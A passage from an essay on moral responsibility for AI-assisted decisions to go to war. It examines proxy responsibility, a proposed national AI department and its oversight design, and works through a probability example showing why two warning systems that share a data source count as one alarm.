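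Someone who accepted the first three steps could instead conclude that governments should keep AI out of decisions on war altogether. Sienknecht reasons this way about fully autonomous weapons with no human in the loop, which she wants states to ban. For software that advises, she prefers proxy responsibility to a ban.

### A web that grows denser

Sienknecht describes proxy responsibility as "second-order", because the person who takes it on did not produce the output. In *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* she places AI within a wider process that involves politicians, the armed forces and companies, each with a different layer of responsibility. She argues that the web of proxy responsibility around a machine must become denser as the machine becomes more autonomous.

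The three uses of AI in decisions on war illustrate the idea. If software only flags unusual ship movements, having one analyst check each alert may be enough. If it forecasts an invasion, somebody also has to answer for whether it is suited to that task, and somebody for how the cabinet paper presents the forecast. If a state authorises underwater vehicles to fire by themselves, nobody reviews each decision to fire as it is made, so people have to answer beforehand for the threshold for firing, the tests, the choice of waters and the order to switch the vehicles on.

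Such a web would have to include the integrators, who fit an AI system into an organisation and link its developers to its users. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht study integrators in *Integrators at war* (2026), and write in their brief for Erskine's report that integrators are in a "sandwich position" between the two groups and that others often overlook them or don't know they exist. If an integrator connects a forecasting model to a satellite feed it wasn't trained on, the developer and the minister might never find out.

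Sienknecht sees a responsibility gap partly because so many people are involved, but her remedy, a denser web of responsibility, would involve even more. It can work only if each person answers for something specific. Otherwise, a second reviewer may assume that the first one checked.

### Whether a leader's decision leaves a gap

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, argues that AI does not necessarily create a responsibility gap. It holds that people are morally responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it, were able to weigh the options and decide, and knew or should have known what could happen. Matthias and Sparrow add that people must have control over events once these are under way. The chapter rejects this condition with the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control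 at that moment, but is still responsible because they knew about the risk and chose to drive. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is in a similar position, because they can foresee that it may kill civilians, even if nobody can predict when or where.

A head of government who orders an attack because of a forecast fits these conditions better than the commander does, since she makes the final choice herself after seeing the forecast. She causes the attack, she can deliberate, and she ought to know that forecasts of war are often wrong. Assaad similarly holds that the people who choose to use targeting software in a given context, not the software, make the decisions on life and death.

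Erskine takes the most definite position, holding that responsibility for going to war remains with a state's political and military leaders and with the relevant executive and legislative bodies, and that AI advice "neither redirects nor dilutes" it. She would add what she calls supplementary responsibilities of restraint, which would cover whether, when and how leaders may use such advice. She and Miller trace the risk of misplaced responsibility to the illusion that a fluent system is an agent that reasons, which would let leaders "off the moral hook". On this view, leaders may be tempted to use the responsibility gap as an excuse, so they need to be told repeatedly that it is one.

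Keeping a human in the loop may not preserve accountability. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, calls the idea that it does a myth, because that person often appears only at the end, to review outputs already shaped by earlier choices of objectives and constraints. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives a supporting example. A soldier orders a drone to fire at a man it has identified as a terror suspect, but a manufacturing fault has made it identify the wrong man. The soldier is responsible for the death, though most people would say less so than if he had used a pistol, because the false information came from the drone. The chapter also accepts that there may be a real gap in responsibility when nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

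In the earlier hypothetical case, the president with 40 minutes to decide is responsible for his strike, even though nobody in the room could vouch for the forecast. When AI only advises, the responsibility gap is therefore narrower than Sienknecht's argument suggests. It may cover the assessment behind an attack, but it clearly does not cover the decision to attack.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call the idea of a responsibility gap incoherent and would drop the term. They think it distracts from "control gaps", in which causal control is not where it ought to be. This is a useful change of emphasis for a cabinet because it draws attention to who should have been able to question or correct the forecast while there was still time. Sienknecht's proposal still works on this view, provided that the department she proposes gives somebody that ability and doesn't just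 identify someone for a later inquiry to hold responsible.

### Too many responsible people

Responsibility in a complex organisation can spread across so many people that no individual seems accountable, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the "problem of many hands". *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* distinguishes this problem from a true gap in responsibility using the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted lights that would have warned the captain. Several people were responsible for the disaster, but it was hard to work out how responsible each of them was.

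The false report about the Chinese ship looks more like the ferry case than a responsibility gap. If the boarding had led to fighting, an inquiry could have questioned the analyst, the officials who passed the report on and the people who chose the AI tools.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that this is the normal result of using AI, and that it produces an abundance of responsibility. He is concerned with answerability, which means that others can reasonably ask people to give their reasons for what they did. In his view, two things together are enough to make a person answerable for a harm:

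- The person caused the harm.
- The person already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

Neither requires the person to be at fault. Kiener borrows Bernard Williams's case of a careful lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. Drivers have a duty to guard against accidents, so the parents can demand an answer from him, though he may only be able to say that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control. If he shrugged and called it bad luck, he would disrespect them.

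Kiener bases this duty on the legal philosopher John Gardner's view that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. If parents had reason to take their children to the beach today and didn't, they have reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver can't undo the death, and giving an answer is part of the next best thing. Kiener admits that this argument isn't conclusive, and that most philosophers don't recognise this form of responsibility. David Shoemaker, for example, thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, which would excuse the driver.

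If the lorry drives itself, Kiener's two conditions may apply to the software engineers, the testers, the compliance officers, the designers of the display and the user. For a warning system, a similar list would run from its developers to the cabinet, but causation is harder to establish. An engineer whose model misread the railway traffic contributed to the war only through ministers who were free to reject the forecast, whereas an engineer's mistake can make an automated lorry crash without anyone else making a decision. Kiener's argument therefore fits automated self-defence better than it fits advice.

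He also weakens Sienknecht's link between opacity and the gap, because answering for a harm is different from explaining how a model works. An intelligence chief can say why she trusted a forecast and what she did to check it without knowing how the model weighed each satellite image. In his brief for Erskine's report, Osonde Osoba also expects that technical explanations of opaque algorithms will not solve the accountability problem. Even if an engineer showed exactly how the model arrived at 80 per cent, it would still be unclear who should have doubted that figure.

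Sienknecht is right that responsibility for AI-shaped decisions seldom falls on one individual, but it doesn't follow that nobody has it. If Kiener is correct, an AI department would mostly sort out responsibility that already exists, which is probably easier than filling a gap in responsibility.

### Whether somebody has to be to blame

Few people think today's AI systems are responsible agents. One reason they aren't, according to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, is that a responsible agent must be capable of being affected by other people's anger or praise. The paper leaves open whether machines might one day meet this condition. The answer would change little for a cabinet, since ministers remain responsible when they act on a careless human official's advice, even though the official is also responsible.

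The claim that someone must always be responsible for lethal force is more open to challenge. The same chapter questions whether a gap in responsibility would necessarily matter morally. Societies hold people responsible partly to prevent a wrong from recurring, and a programmer may be able to ensure that by repairing the system. Societies also hold people responsible to affirm the victim's worth, but a funeral can do that too.

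Both points are weaker when a government has started a war by mistake. Engineers can't be confident that they have repaired a warning system, because there are so few wars to test it on, and the repair doesn't address the cabinet's haste. The victims' own community holds the funeral, but the families across the border lack an answer from the state that attacked them, so Kiener's parents are the better comparison.

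Sienknecht's wording is still too demanding if it means that somebody must be to blame whenever such a war turns out to have been a mistake. Governments can make mistakes even after careful work by honest human analysts, and then there may be nobody to blame. It would be odd to insist that somebody is to blame merely because the analysts used software. It is more reasonable to require that somebody always account for the decision, and that they be blamed if their account reveals carelessness or worse.

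Leaders would still be responsible for their decisions if they kept AI out of them. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) discusses Michael Walzer's problem of "dirty hands", in which leaders may have to use violence to prevent a greater evil but remain responsible for the wrong they do. Filler points out that a commander who knowingly keeps to a less discriminating human process, when a more precise AI-enabled one could reasonably spare civilians, may also have dirty hands. By the same reasoning, a prime minister who switched off a reliable warning system and was then taken by surprise would have to justify that choice.

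### Taking responsibility in advance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists among the usual conditions of responsibility a causal connection to the outcome, normally with some control over it, and knowledge of the possible consequences. A minister can't acquire either by announcing after a disaster that she takes full responsibility. Her statement may be an apology or the start of a resignation, but it doesn't make her the person whose carelessness caused the disaster.

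A commitment made beforehand can achieve more, because it creates a duty. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* calls this role responsibility, and gives the example of a scientist whose job includes making sure a laboratory is properly sealed. If she neglects this and toxins escape, her colleagues can fairly blame her. Similarly, an official who agrees to vouch for a warning system takes on a duty to find out how it performs, and is to blame for her own failure if she doesn't. Proxy responsibility makes most sense when understood this way, since the machine has no guilt that a person could take on.

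To carry out such a duty, the official needs the information about data, testing and past errors that meaningful control requires, and enough time with the supplier's engineers to get it. She also needs the power to change what the leader hears by correcting a figure, attaching a warning or refusing to sign. If the cabinet consults her only after it has decided, her work can't affect the decision and she can't fairly answer for any part of it.

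Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, sets out a general theory of acting through proxies, such as an estate agent who sells a house for its owner. His account differs from Sienknecht's in ways that help to test hers. The principal, in this case the owner, authorises the proxy to act, and can pass on only powers that the principal has. Both must be agents with intentions of their own, and both must accept their roles voluntarily. The principal is the author of what the proxy does as long as the proxy stays within the limits of the authorisation.

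On this theory a forecasting model could be neither principal nor proxy, because it has no intentions and can't authorise anybody. An official who takes responsibility for its output is therefore not its proxy in Garcia-Godinez's sense. Sienknecht uses the word differently, for a person who stands in where a responsible agent is missing. Garcia-Godinez's theory does fit a government and its advisers. A government could authorise an AI department to judge forecasts on its behalf, and while the department kept to that task, the government would be the author of the judgement and couldn't later disown it. If the advisers went further and urged the cabinet to attack, they would be speaking for themselves.

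The condition of acceptance would protect junior staff, since a ministry could not decide after a failed operation that the analyst who happened to run the software had been its responsible person. Principals also can't authorise what they have no right to do, so a government couldn't make an unlawful attack lawful by having experts approve the forecast behind it.

The argument for some kind of institution is fairly strong, because one official is unlikely to understand the software, the adversary and the law equally well, and because officials change jobs. If AI disrupts lines of accountability, as Erskine and Davis expect, somebody will also have to redraw them. But an existing office might be able to do all this, so the argument doesn't prove that a state needs a new department. Sienknecht's brief calls an AI department "advisable", which is about as much as her premises support.

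### The scapegoat and the alibi

The main objection to the proposal is that Sienknecht's department would only advise. If responsibility requires some control over the outcome, assigning it to a body with no control seems wrong, and the people who do have control may benefit from the arrangement.

*Blame shifting and blame obfuscation* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) describes research on governments that delegate tasks to third parties such as the European Union. The third party attracts the public's attention, and the government can play down its own part and emphasize the third party's. An AI department would be a less convincing culprit than the EU because it wouldn't carry out policy, so a minister would struggle to blame its experts for starting a war. She could still quite easily say that they had told her the forecast was sound.

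In research on automation, Porter, Ryan and Habli warn that keeping a person in the loop can leave the nearest operator with an unfair share of the blame for failures that the operator could hardly control or understand. Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. According to an article on AIhub, these people also quietly make the corrections that prevent most failures, while the AI gets the credit for being reliable. An AI department could easily end up in this position. The software's reputation would improve each time the department caught a bad forecast before the cabinet saw it, but the department could be blamed for one it missed.

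Suppose the director of a national AI department has half an hour to review a forecast. She can't see the training data, so she notes this on the fourth page and signs. The cabinet orders a strike, and the threat turns out to have been an exercise. At the inquiry, the prime minister says he relied on the director's signature, and she replies that she had noted the problem. Without the department, he would have had to explain why he believed the forecast, so in this case the department has made it harder to hold him to account.

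Leaders could also use the department as an excuse before they act, which is harder to detect than using it as one afterwards. Erskine's risk of misplaced responsibility applies to a panel of experts as well as to software. Leaders might feel more comfortable leaving the duty of restraint to experts than to software, because experts are moral agents.

The best reply is that giving responsibility to one person doesn't take it from another. A company's directors still answer for its accounts even though an auditor answers for the audit. Similarly, an AI department would answer for its judgement of the software, while the cabinet would still answer for its decision to rely on the forecast and go to war. Erskine's and Kiener's positions both support this. Sienknecht can agree too, because she wants the department to enable individuals to take responsibility and doesn't say that leaders should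 have less.

The reply succeeds as a point of ethics, but it doesn't prevent a prime minister from misleading the public about who was responsible for what. Preventing that depends on how a state designs the department. Before any crisis, the state would need a written division of duties, agreed to by the people named in it. The director would need the right to state in the first line of her advice that she could not assess a forecast. Someone outside the government would need to be able to see that advice later, because the public would otherwise have only the prime minister's account of it.

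Rules about expert advice often make leaders explain themselves when they reject it, which makes accepting it the safer choice for them. If a prime minister also had to give written reasons for following an AI forecast, he would have to show that he had thought about the matter himself, and he could less easily use the department's approval as an excuse.

The objection also means that the department can't be too weak. A veto over war would give its members control, but it would let unelected experts overrule a government, and Sienknecht doesn't propose one. The power to refuse to certify a forecast for a particular decision might be enough. The cabinet could still go to war, but it would have to make its case without the forecast or admit that it was relying on one its own experts had refused to certify.

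## The proposed AI department: members, place and tasks

Sienknecht's recommendations for an AI department, in her brief for Erskine's policy report, take up only a few sentences. They can be sorted under four headings:

- Role: the department advises the groups that take part in a decision to use force, and combines technical, political and ethical expertise.
- Place: it sits "at the nexus of the political, military, legal, and economic systems". It belongs to the military's organisation, through what Sienknecht calls horizontal integration, and has strong links to the other three systems.
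- Members: experts in civil society, law, ethics and technology, together with integrators, decision-makers and developers.
- Purpose: to give ethical guidance, to act as "a mechanism for democratic oversight", and to make proxy responsibility possible.

Because the department would advise several groups and work with the analysts, it could question a forecast before ministers saw it, while the analysts still had the raw material. A body that advised only the prime minister would usually see only the condensed assessment.

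In a conference paper, *Proxy Responsibility for AI-based Decisions in the Resort-to-Force* (2025), Sienknecht adds that states should divide the decision process into compartments, with the AI department connecting the institutions involved. Compartments could make it clearer who is responsible for the intelligence assessment, the military options and the legal opinion, but they could also stop people in one compartment from seeing what people in another had relied on. In the case of the president with 40 minutes to decide, the planners and lawyers all took the same forecast as fact, and a department that worked with both groups might have noticed. Sienknecht concedes that "a substitute is never as good as the original", meaning the human whom the machine has replaced, and accepts that the department would need safeguards.

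### Beside the chain of command

Sienknecht doesn't define "horizontal" in her brief. In most organisations, a horizontal relationship links units at the same level, rather than a superior and a subordinate. On that reading, the AI department would work alongside the military's intelligence, planning and legal branches and deal with each of them directly. An analyst who doubted a forecast could phone the department without first asking her commander. But the department couldn't order the intelligence branch to withdraw a forecast. It would have to persuade the branch or go to somebody with the authority to give that order.

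The list of members mixes people who would judge AI systems with people who have an interest in the result. Developers know a system's weak points best, but their employers profit if the department approves it. A minister would learn more by taking part than by reading a memo, but she would also be vouching for advice that she herself receives. Sienknecht doesn't say how many members of each kind the department should have, or whether they would vote. A state could ask developers to answer questions and then leave, and invite ministers to exercises without making them members, though this would depart from Sienknecht's list.

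### Appointment, secrets and access

Sienknecht's brief leaves any state that adopts the idea to decide who appoints the department's members, whom they report to, which secrets they may see, and what access they have to models and data. The state would also have to decide whether leaders must seek the department's advice or respond to it, whether the advice is published, and whether the department can delay a decision. No government appears to have adopted the proposal, so any claim about how these choices would affect human control is an untested inference from the seven conditions for meaningful control.

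A defence minister who appoints the members can quickly find people who know the military. But a director who hopes for a second term would then have a reason not to challenge a forecast the minister likes, leaving advisers less room to dissent. Parliament could appoint more independent members, but party bargaining might leave posts empty for months. A single fixed term, with dismissal only for stated reasons, would protect dissent under either method. The terms of employment also affect dissent. Müller and colleagues warn that powerful users of an AI system can overrule the integrators who question it, and can dismiss those who work as outside consultants.

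A department that reports to the head of the armed forces would hear about new systems early, but its warnings would pass through the people who had chosen the software. If it reports to the cabinet, its doubts reach the person who must be able to reject the advice. Reporting to parliament would do most for accountability, but the law may not allow it while an operation is under way. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) examined whether legislative oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia could receive a notice that the government had authorised an autonomous cyber weapon. At most one of the six could lawfully do so today, because the laws that give these bodies access to secrets often exclude information about particular ongoing operations. India's defence committee has no statutory right to classified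 operational briefings. A department could report to the cabinet on each decision and to parliament on its general work. This would avoid much of the legal difficulty but leave parliament uninformed at the critical moment.

Full security clearance for every member would let the whole department see the images and intercepts behind a forecast. It would also favour former officials, who already hold clearances, over academics and campaigners. The alternative is a small cleared group and a larger uncleared panel. Similarly, US law lets the president, in extraordinary circumstances, initially disclose a covert action to only eight members of Congress. The danger is that the cleared group would consist of engineers and intelligence officers, while the ethicists and civil society members would write general principles in peacetime and be absent in a crisis. To have all three kinds of expertise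 available then, a state would need to clear at least one person of each kind and a deputy for each.

Access to the software could mean reading the supplier's documents, querying the model, or examining its training data, logs and live sources. Documents alone barely meet the condition that advisers know what lies behind an assessment. Members could query the model to check how consistent its recommendations were, but they would need access to the data to see whether two systems had drawn on the same source. Sarah Logan of ANU notes in her brief for Erskine's report that intelligence agencies can't easily interrogate data acquired from vendors. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that the state stays legally accountable for military action while companies control much of the technology, and that human oversight becomes fragile when outsiders govern the options,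 refusals and defaults that a model presents. This is another reason to write access into the contract, as Deeks recommends.

### Duties to ask, answer and publish

If consultation is voluntary, a leader who is in a hurry or has already decided will probably skip it. A duty to consult whenever AI has contributed to an assessment would be stronger, but it would work only if someone knew that AI had been used. Readers of the false report on the Chinese ship probably didn't know. Analysts would therefore have to label any assessment that relied on AI and name the system. Alternatively, the department could automatically receive every AI-assisted warning at the same time as ministers do. This would do the most to ensure that warnings include their sources and error rates, although the number of warnings might overwhelm a small staff.

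Without a duty to answer, a prime minister could leave the department's objection unread and no one would find out. An oral answer at a cabinet meeting takes little time, but the minutes are the only record of it. A written answer of a few lines, whether or not the prime minister follows the advice, would show that a person had considered it and give a later inquiry something to examine.

Immediate publication could show an adversary what sets off the warning system, and permanent secrecy would leave the public with the government's account alone. Malik and colleagues propose a middle course for cyber weapons:

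1. The government notifies a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising the weapon. It confirms that it has assessed proportionality, and identifies the scope of the target and the foreseeable side effects.
2. The committee questions the people who carried out the internal review, in closed session.
3. The committee publishes a finding, with secret material removed.

They reason that officials can easily write a misleading summary, but would struggle to keep a false story consistent under repeated questioning. They know of no direct test of this idea. An AI department could fit into the second step, with its members as witnesses. But 72 hours after authorisation the war might already have begun, so the procedure would improve accountability for the decision but not the decision itself. Whoever removes the secret material also has some power over what the public learns. In Britain,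 for example, the Prime Minister reviews the Intelligence and Security Committee's reports before publication.

Without the power to delay a decision to go to war, the department depends entirely on ministers being willing to wait. A veto would go too far, since it could stop a justified defence. Companies have faced a similar choice between advisory and binding powers. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* cites Meta's Oversight Board as one that makes binding decisions. Those decisions concern social media content, though, and the company can usually restore a post it took down by mistake, whereas a government can't recover hours lost during an invasion.

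An intermediate option is a fixed pause, for example of 12 hours, that the department could trigger and the head of government could cancel in writing. The pause would allow time for dissent and an independent assessment while leaving the decision with an elected leader. If an attack was under way, the leader could cancel the pause in a minute, but the cancellation would be on record. How much time a real crisis would leave for dissent and assessment is a separate problem.

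Automatic notice of forecasts and access to the data behind them probably matter most, because even a department with independent members can't give useful advice on a forecast if it doesn't hear of it or can't trace the forecast's sources.

### Overseeing the military from inside it

The best argument for placing the department inside the military, as Sienknecht proposes, is that its staff would learn of new software before the army bought it, know the officers who use it, and see how those officers present its output. Outside reviewers often arrive after the important choices have been made.

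But insiders depend on the organisation they watch for their budget, their information and often their next job. An officer who joins the department for two years will return to a branch whose software she has criticised. Müller and colleagues describe how differences in rank can produce "employee silence", in which staff do not report problems they see with an AI system. In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (2026), Küsters and Conradie found the same weakness in AI targeting, where incentives and political resistance to accountability undermine human oversight even though it nominally satisfies the rule that a human be in the loop. An AI department could similarly attend every meeting without influencing decisions.

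Its members would suffer from that too. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a chapter on civilian harm caused by teams of people and AI, warns that when militaries pair good people badly with AI, those people may detach themselves from responsibility, absorb the blame for failures, or suffer moral injury. The chapter concerns targeting, but an ethicist whose warnings the cabinet repeatedly ignored would be in much the same position. The chapter also recommends that militaries measure how decision-making changes when they introduce AI. An AI department could do that for its own advice by recording how often a warning led anyone to change an assessment or a plan.

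The department's place in the military also does not match its subject, because civilian leaders usually decide whether to go to war and some intelligence agencies are civilian. Erskine and Miller point out that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, civilian and military, which often treat one another as rivals. Horizontal integration into the military would not give the department the right to inspect a civilian agency's system. It also would not help much if the pressure to accept a forecast came from the prime minister's own office.

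The claim to democratic oversight is the weakest part of the outline. Experts from civil society may represent concerns that generals overlook, but nobody elected them, and voters and their representatives cannot object to secret advice. The department could serve as democratic oversight only if its "strong links" to the political and legal systems became legal rights. The director would need the right to write to the cabinet without a general's permission and to answer a parliamentary committee's questions, and parliament would need to set the department's budget separately. Even then, a committee outside the military would do the overseeing, and the department would be its best source of information.

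### Approving systems in peacetime

Most of the department's work would come before any crisis. Müller and colleagues describe how an AI project for decisions on war usually runs. Officials discuss a problem that software might solve, and users, integrators and developers agree on a specification. Developers then collect data, build the model and test it. Integrators fit it into the decision process and train the users, and maintenance continues as long as anyone uses the model.

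Müller and colleagues want integrators to ask at the outset whether the state can use such a system responsibly. The answer may be to keep the existing process without AI. An AI department could ask the ministry the same question, and might be the first to do so, because decision-support software attracts little public scrutiny.

If the department allows a project to proceed, it should approve the software for a stated purpose. A warning system might be good enough to justify sending a reconnaissance aircraft but not mobilising reserves. For each approved system, the department would record the data sources, the people responsible for it, how often it has detected real preparations for war and how often it has raised false alarms. Ashley Deeks also proposes a test with allies, in which their AI systems work together and then against one another to show how they interact.

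The department would need to review AI systems again after approving them. Oxford Law Blogs (2026), discussing company boards, argues that a board must reconsider its approval of an AI system whenever the conditions behind it may have changed. It adds that audit reports and details of the training data describe the system as the company bought it, which may differ from the system now in operation. A new satellite feed, a different border or an update from the supplier could change a warning system's error rates, so the department would need to hear from users after approval. The Center for War Studies' *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (2025) likewise calls for feedback between users and developers throughout a system's life, including after deployment.

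Ordinary user testing won't work well for a warning system for heads of government, because it has only a handful of users and they change with elections. Exercises would have to make up for this. They would also let ministers learn what the department does before they need its help.

If approved systems are too slow or awkward, leaders will use something else, and a department can't vouch for a forecast that a minister got from a chatbot on his own phone. Müller and colleagues recall that senior American officials discussed an imminent operation in Yemen in a group on the messaging app Signal, to which one of them had accidentally added a journalist. The app's encryption was sound, but the officials were using a consumer product for war planning without specialist help.

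### One alarm and then another

Suppose that in peacetime the department has approved a warning system that the army uses to watch a neighbouring state. The system detects 90 per cent of preparations for an attack. It gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of months without such preparations. Political experts estimate from the history of the two countries that the chance the neighbour is preparing an attack in any given month is 2 per cent.

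The system raises an alarm. The chance that the neighbour is even preparing an attack is then about 27 per cent, but a minister who has heard that the system is "90 per cent accurate" might conclude that the chance of an attack is 90 per cent. Imagining 10,000 months like this one makes the lower figure clear.

| | Neighbour is preparing an attack | Neighbour is not preparing an attack | Share of alarms that are right |
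|---|---|---|---|
| All months | 200 | 9,800 | |
| Months in which the army's system raises an alarm | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Months in which a second, independent system also does | 162 | 24.5 | 87% |

The system catches 180 of the 200 real cases. But quiet months are so much more common that false alarms in 5 per cent of them add up to 490, so 180 of the 670 alarms are correct.

An hour later a civilian intelligence agency reports that its own system, which has the same error rates, has also raised an alarm. If the two systems make their errors independently, the second will confirm 90 per cent of the 180 correct alarms and 5 per cent of the 490 false ones, so the chance that the alarm is correct rises to about 87 per cent.

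The same result follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The starting odds are 2 to 98. An alarm is 18 times as likely when the neighbour is preparing an attack as when it isn't (90 divided by 5), so one alarm raises the odds to 36 to 98, a probability of 27 per cent. A second, independent alarm multiplies the odds by 18 again, making them 648 to 98, or 87 per cent.

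If the agency's system processes the same satellite feed in the same way, it will raise an alarm every time the army's system does, right or wrong. The second alarm adds nothing, and the chance is still 27 per cent. Even partial copying makes a second alarm less reassuring than one might expect. If the second system copies one in ten of the first system's alarms, whether false or correct, and otherwise works independently, the chance after two alarms is about 70 per cent. If it copies half of them, the chance is about 40 per cent.

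Erskine and Miller expect rival agencies to run their own AI systems, so a leader may receive competing assessments, or a merged one that reflects only what the systems have in common. Competing assessments would warn the leader that something was uncertain. Agreement could do more harm if the agencies agreed only because they had bought the same images. A merged assessment would hide this problem, since its readers couldn't tell whether it contained one independent warning or two. Spotting the problem requires someone with access to both agencies, which is the best practical argument for a department that works across institutions, and a reason not to confine it to the military.

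### What each kind of member adds

The technical members trace both alarms to their sources. They find that the agency's system uses the army's satellite feed, so the two alarms count as one, and the chance that it is correct is 27 per cent, not 87. They also ask whether the 5 per cent rate of false alarms applies this month. If the neighbour is holding its annual exercise, and the system has given false alarms in 20 per cent of past exercise months, the chance drops to about 8 per cent.

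The technical members should concentrate on false alarms. The 90 per cent detection rate might rest on only ten real cases, and the true rate could easily be much lower. Even at 55 per cent, though, the chance that an alarm is real would fall only from 27 to about 18 per cent, whereas lowering the false alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent would raise it to 65 per cent. The false alarm rate is also easier to measure, because there are many more quiet months than real cases.

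The political members question the starting estimate of 2 per cent. If the neighbour has just issued an ultimatum, they might start from 10 per cent, and one alarm would then mean a chance of about 67 per cent. They have to check with the technical members first, because the system may already have factored in the ultimatum if it uses news reports. They also know that governments sometimes prepare an attack to extract a concession. If half of such preparations end without an attack, the chance of war is only about 43 per cent, even if the 87 per cent chance of preparations is correct. Lawyers would add that preparations are not yet an armed attack.

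For the ethical members, the issue is what a given chance would justify. Assume for simplicity that real preparations always lead to an attack, which would kill 10,000 people. The planners say that striking first would prevent it but kill 2,000. An ethicist asks about a third option, reinforcing the border, and the planners estimate that this would reduce the deaths in an attack to 4,000. Multiplying the deaths by their probability gives these averages:

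| Option | Expected deaths at 27% | Expected deaths at 87% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2,700 | 8,700 |
| Reinforce the border | 1,100 | 3,500 |
| Strike first | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Even at 27 per cent, striking looks better than waiting, the planners' other original option, but reinforcing the border is better than either. At 87 per cent the strike has the lowest figure, and a cabinet might decide on that basis alone. An ethicist would object that the table treats people the state kills as equivalent to people it fails to protect. About one such strike in eight would kill 2,000 people in a country that was not preparing to attack. The table also leaves out whether talks could still succeed and what would happen after the strike. Renic's point that success is hard to define applies here too.

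The department could put all this on half a page, signed by its director. It would report that the two alarms share a source and so count as one, and that the chance of preparations is about 27 per cent, or 8 per cent if this is the annual exercise. It would advise the cabinet to send an aircraft to collect evidence that neither system has used, reinforce the border, call the neighbour's leader and meet again the next day. Independent evidence as reliable as the warning system would raise the chance from 27 per cent to about 87 per cent if it supported the alarm, or lower it to about 4 per cent if it didn't. Either way, the cabinet would learn much more than it did from the second alarm.

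Real probabilities would be less exact than these, and members would argue about all of them. The calculation is still useful because it shows which disagreements matter most. Members need to settle whether two agencies use the same satellite feed before they debate whether the system detects 85 or 90 per cent of preparations.

Independence also matters among people. Müller and colleagues suggest that a state require several independent human verifications before it attacks on a language model's advice. Three officials who have read the same report would formally satisfy this rule, but their checks would amount to only one independent verification. The department could avoid this by having its political members write down their own estimates before they see the forecast.

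### Reviewing the decision afterwards

A review can rarely establish whether a decision to go to war was right. Müller and colleagues explain that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise, and that a pre-emptive strike based on an AI's reading of a neighbour's troop movements is nearly impossible to prove wrong. After a strike, the neighbour will deny that it was planning an attack. If the cabinet reinforces the border instead and no attack comes, the reinforcements may have deterred one, or there may never have been a plan.

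The review can examine how the cabinet reached its decision, including when the alarm arrived, whether anyone noticed the shared satellite feed, what the department advised, and what answer it received. This depends on records. Müller and colleagues recommend logging all of a language model's inputs and outputs. In Erskine and Miller's summary, Logan says that governments now produce documents, such as minutes, when they deliberate about war, and that these allow people to hold leaders to account later. Logan worries that AI may leave uncertainty in their place, and suggests borrowing from the rules of evidence in international criminal law, which allow courts to apportion accountability without complete internal records or certainty about every step.

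Deeks recommends that defence ministries be open about their reviews of AI errors and model them on reviews of civilian casualties. For decisions on war, reviewers should also examine false alarms that did not lead to war. With the error rates in the example, the army's system would produce about six false alarms in ten years, far more than the number of wars, and reviewers could see from each one how officials behaved when they believed the threat might be real. If officials accepted a second alarm without asking about its source, the department could change the procedure before a dangerous case arose.

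The department shouldn't lead the review of its own work. It approved the system and advised on the alarm, so it has as much reason as the army to find that everything went well. A parliamentary committee or an independent inquiry could lead, with the department supplying the logs and its members answering questions in private. If the review found an attack unwarranted, the government would need a way to compensate the victims. Müller and colleagues advise governments to settle that policy in advance.

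## Other ways to organise expert scrutiny

Several of Sienknecht's colleagues in the ANU project have also proposed ways to apply expertise to AI advice about war. One proposal would give specialists a part in making the decision. Others would train officials to challenge the software's output, raise the status of the people who install it, or bar its use until it passes a safety review. A state could adopt any of these with or without an AI department.

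### Experts in the loop

The sociologist Jenny Davis wants senior specialists to be core decision-makers whenever AI contributes to a decision on war. In her brief for Erskine's policy report, she calls this "experts-in-the-loop" and gives high-ranking officers and intelligence specialists as examples. She would prohibit full automation of decisions to use force, and she thinks relying on technicians is inadequate. AI increases the amount of information, the speed of action and the scale of the effects, and Davis argues that interpreting that information and thinking through the consequences requires deep knowledge of the subject.

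If troops were massing near a border, a technician could confirm that the warning software was running normally. A specialist in the neighbour's army might recognise the brigades in the satellite images as the ones it sends on exercise every autumn, but probably wouldn't discover that two warning systems shared a satellite feed. For AI in the conduct of war, CSIS's *Help Wanted* recommends structured tools that combine the knowledge of soldiers and technical experts, which gives technicians a larger role than Davis does.

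Davis would require her specialists to take basic technical training, and she wants governments to keep training and assessing them in their own subjects. The second requirement is easy to neglect, but analysts who mostly review a model's summaries get less practice reading the original reports, so a ministry could slowly lose the expertise it relies on. Osonde Osoba, another contributor to the project, is less worried about such deskilling and regards it as a consequence of useful specialisation. That may be true of translating intercepts or sorting images, but Davis's design depends on people who can judge a neighbouring state's intentions without the model.

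The main attraction of Davis's design is that the experts would have power to match their responsibility. A prime minister can ignore an adviser's memo more easily than somebody whose agreement he needs. Her brief doesn't specify whether the experts would vote or whether elected leaders could overrule them. If leaders could, a "core decision-maker" may have little more than the seat that military and intelligence chiefs already have in many national security councils. If they couldn't, unelected officials would share the power to start a war. Letting leaders overrule the experts is easier to defend in a democracy, but then the new parts of the proposal are just the training and the refusal to let technicians replace specialists.

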